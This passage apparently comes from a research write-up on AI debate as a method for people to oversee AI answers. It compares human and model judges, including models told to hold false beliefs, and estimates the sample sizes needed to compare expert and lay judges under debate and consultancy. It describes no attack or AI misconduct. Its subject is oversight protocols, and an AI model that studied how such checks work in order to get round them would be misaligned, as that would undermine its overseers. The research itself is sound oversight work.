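Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to people and language models. They had some of the models answer as themselves and told others to hold a false general belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People with a true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People with a false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
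| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2, instructed to hold a false belief | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to hold a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model in the table, had more knowledge of these topics than the human participants did. It scored 72% before reading the debate, compared with about 48% for people, but reading the debate erased its lead. In subject knowledge and general skill, it is nearly the opposite of a skilled layperson, who knows little about the subject but can follow an argument.

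Gemma's accuracy also depended on the order of the arguments. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first, and 27% when it came second. Llama showed the same pattern, with 83% and 42%. The order of the speakers may sway people too, but researchers learn very little about the quality of the arguments from a judge that mostly sides with the first speaker.

Models instructed to hold a false belief are poor substitutes for misinformed people. People with false beliefs became much more accurate after reading a debate, while GPT-5.2 and Claude moved further from the truth. These models presumably still had the correct facts from their training. They were instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have found these instructions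 contradictory, so a model that did not change its mind may just have been following the instruction to keep its assigned point of view.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did improve, so a researcher could get either result depending on the model they chose. Model judges are still useful for testing many versions of a method cheaply and discovering patterns such as the moderate gap. But making a model weaker changes its knowledge, reasoning and sensitivity to wording all at once. Choosing a school-leaver over a chemist also changes all three, but in different proportions, so results from a weak model can't settle which of the two to recruit.

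### An experiment that would compare the pools directly

The direct test would have adjacent experts and laypeople each judge the same questions, some with debate and some with a comparison method such as consultancy. Researchers would then calculate the advantage of debate within each group and compare the two.

None of the human experiments by Michael, Khan, Liu, Carro and their colleagues compared experts from other fields with laypeople under two oversight methods. Carro and colleagues used the closest design, which crossed two methods with true and false beliefs and had between 32 and 48 people in each of its four cells. With groups that small, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in debate's advantage between the two kinds of judge only if that difference were more than 40 points.

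A more realistic target is the 10-point advantage in accuracy that human debate had over consultancy in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. Accuracy averaged 79% across the two methods. Suppose debate has this 10-point advantage with one pool of judges and none with the other.

1. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so with 79% accuracy its variance is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.166.
2. The comparison involves four averages, one for each cell. With n independent verdicts per cell, the variance of the result is 4 × 0.166 ÷ n.
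3. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error.
4. Solving 0.10 = 2.8 × √(0.664 ÷ n) gives n ≈ 520, or about 2,100 verdicts in all.

Testing whether debate beats consultancy in a single pool would take about 260 verdicts per cell. The crossed experiment needs twice as many per cell, and has twice as many cells. The requirement changes quickly with the assumptions:

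| Debate's advantage in each pool | Average accuracy | Verdicts per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points and none | 79% | 130 | 520 |
| 10 points and none | 79% | 520 | 2,100 |
| 10 points and none | 58% | 765 | 3,100 |
| 10 points and 5 points | 79% | 2,100 | 8,300 |

The fourth row may be the most realistic, since debate would probably help both pools to some extent. Few research groups could collect 8,300 verdicts. If a study of 2,100 verdicts found no difference between the pools, a moderate difference would therefore still be quite possible.

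### Making the experiment affordable

These totals assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same person are not. If judges' true accuracies vary by 10 points around the average, and each judge gives ten verdicts using one method, researchers would need about 800 verdicts per cell instead of 520. That would require 80 judges per cell, or 320 people across the four cells.

A study would need far fewer judges if each one used both debate and consultancy, on different questions. A good judge would then raise the scores for both methods, so her ability would mostly cancel out of the comparison. About 50 adjacent experts and 50 laypeople would be enough if each gave ten verdicts with each method. This estimate assumes that debate helps everyone in a pool equally, and the study would need more judges if debate helped some people much more than others.

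Even so, the adjacent experts would give about 1,000 verdicts in total. At half an hour each, that is 500 hours of work by people with doctorates. The researchers would also need many different questions, because a handful could happen to suit one pool of judges.

Researchers could not get a pool of laypeople just by recruiting from a freelance platform. Of the 107 people in the second study of *Confirmation bias* who reported their education, 88 had at least a bachelor's degree, including 48 with a postgraduate degree, 6 of whom had a doctorate. Researchers would have to select both the laypeople and the experts from other fields by the level and subject of their training, but could recruit both groups through the same platform to keep pay and working conditions the same.

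Open consultancy is a more realistic comparison than ordinary consultancy. *Confirmation bias* reports no known published test in which human judges did better with another oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. But if the consultant is right 84% of the time, only about 83 of the 520 verdicts in a cell would concern a wrong answer, compared with 260 in ordinary consultancy. Researchers could use open consultancy and include more questions that the consultant gets wrong, as long as they report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

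### Allowing for what the pools already know

Prior knowledge could make debate's advantage differ between the pools even if both judged unfamiliar questions equally well. Suppose that on questions they don't know, both pools are right 75% of the time with debate and 65% with consultancy. Debate's advantage would be 10 points among laypeople who know none of the answers, but only 7 among adjacent experts who know 30% of them.

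Dividing the experts' 7 points by the 70% of questions they didn't know gives 10 points again. Researchers can make this correction if they record each judge's answer and confidence before showing them any arguments, as Carro and colleagues did. Adding some questions about Lojban or withheld stories would help show whether any remaining difference came from general skill or from knowledge of a neighbouring subject.
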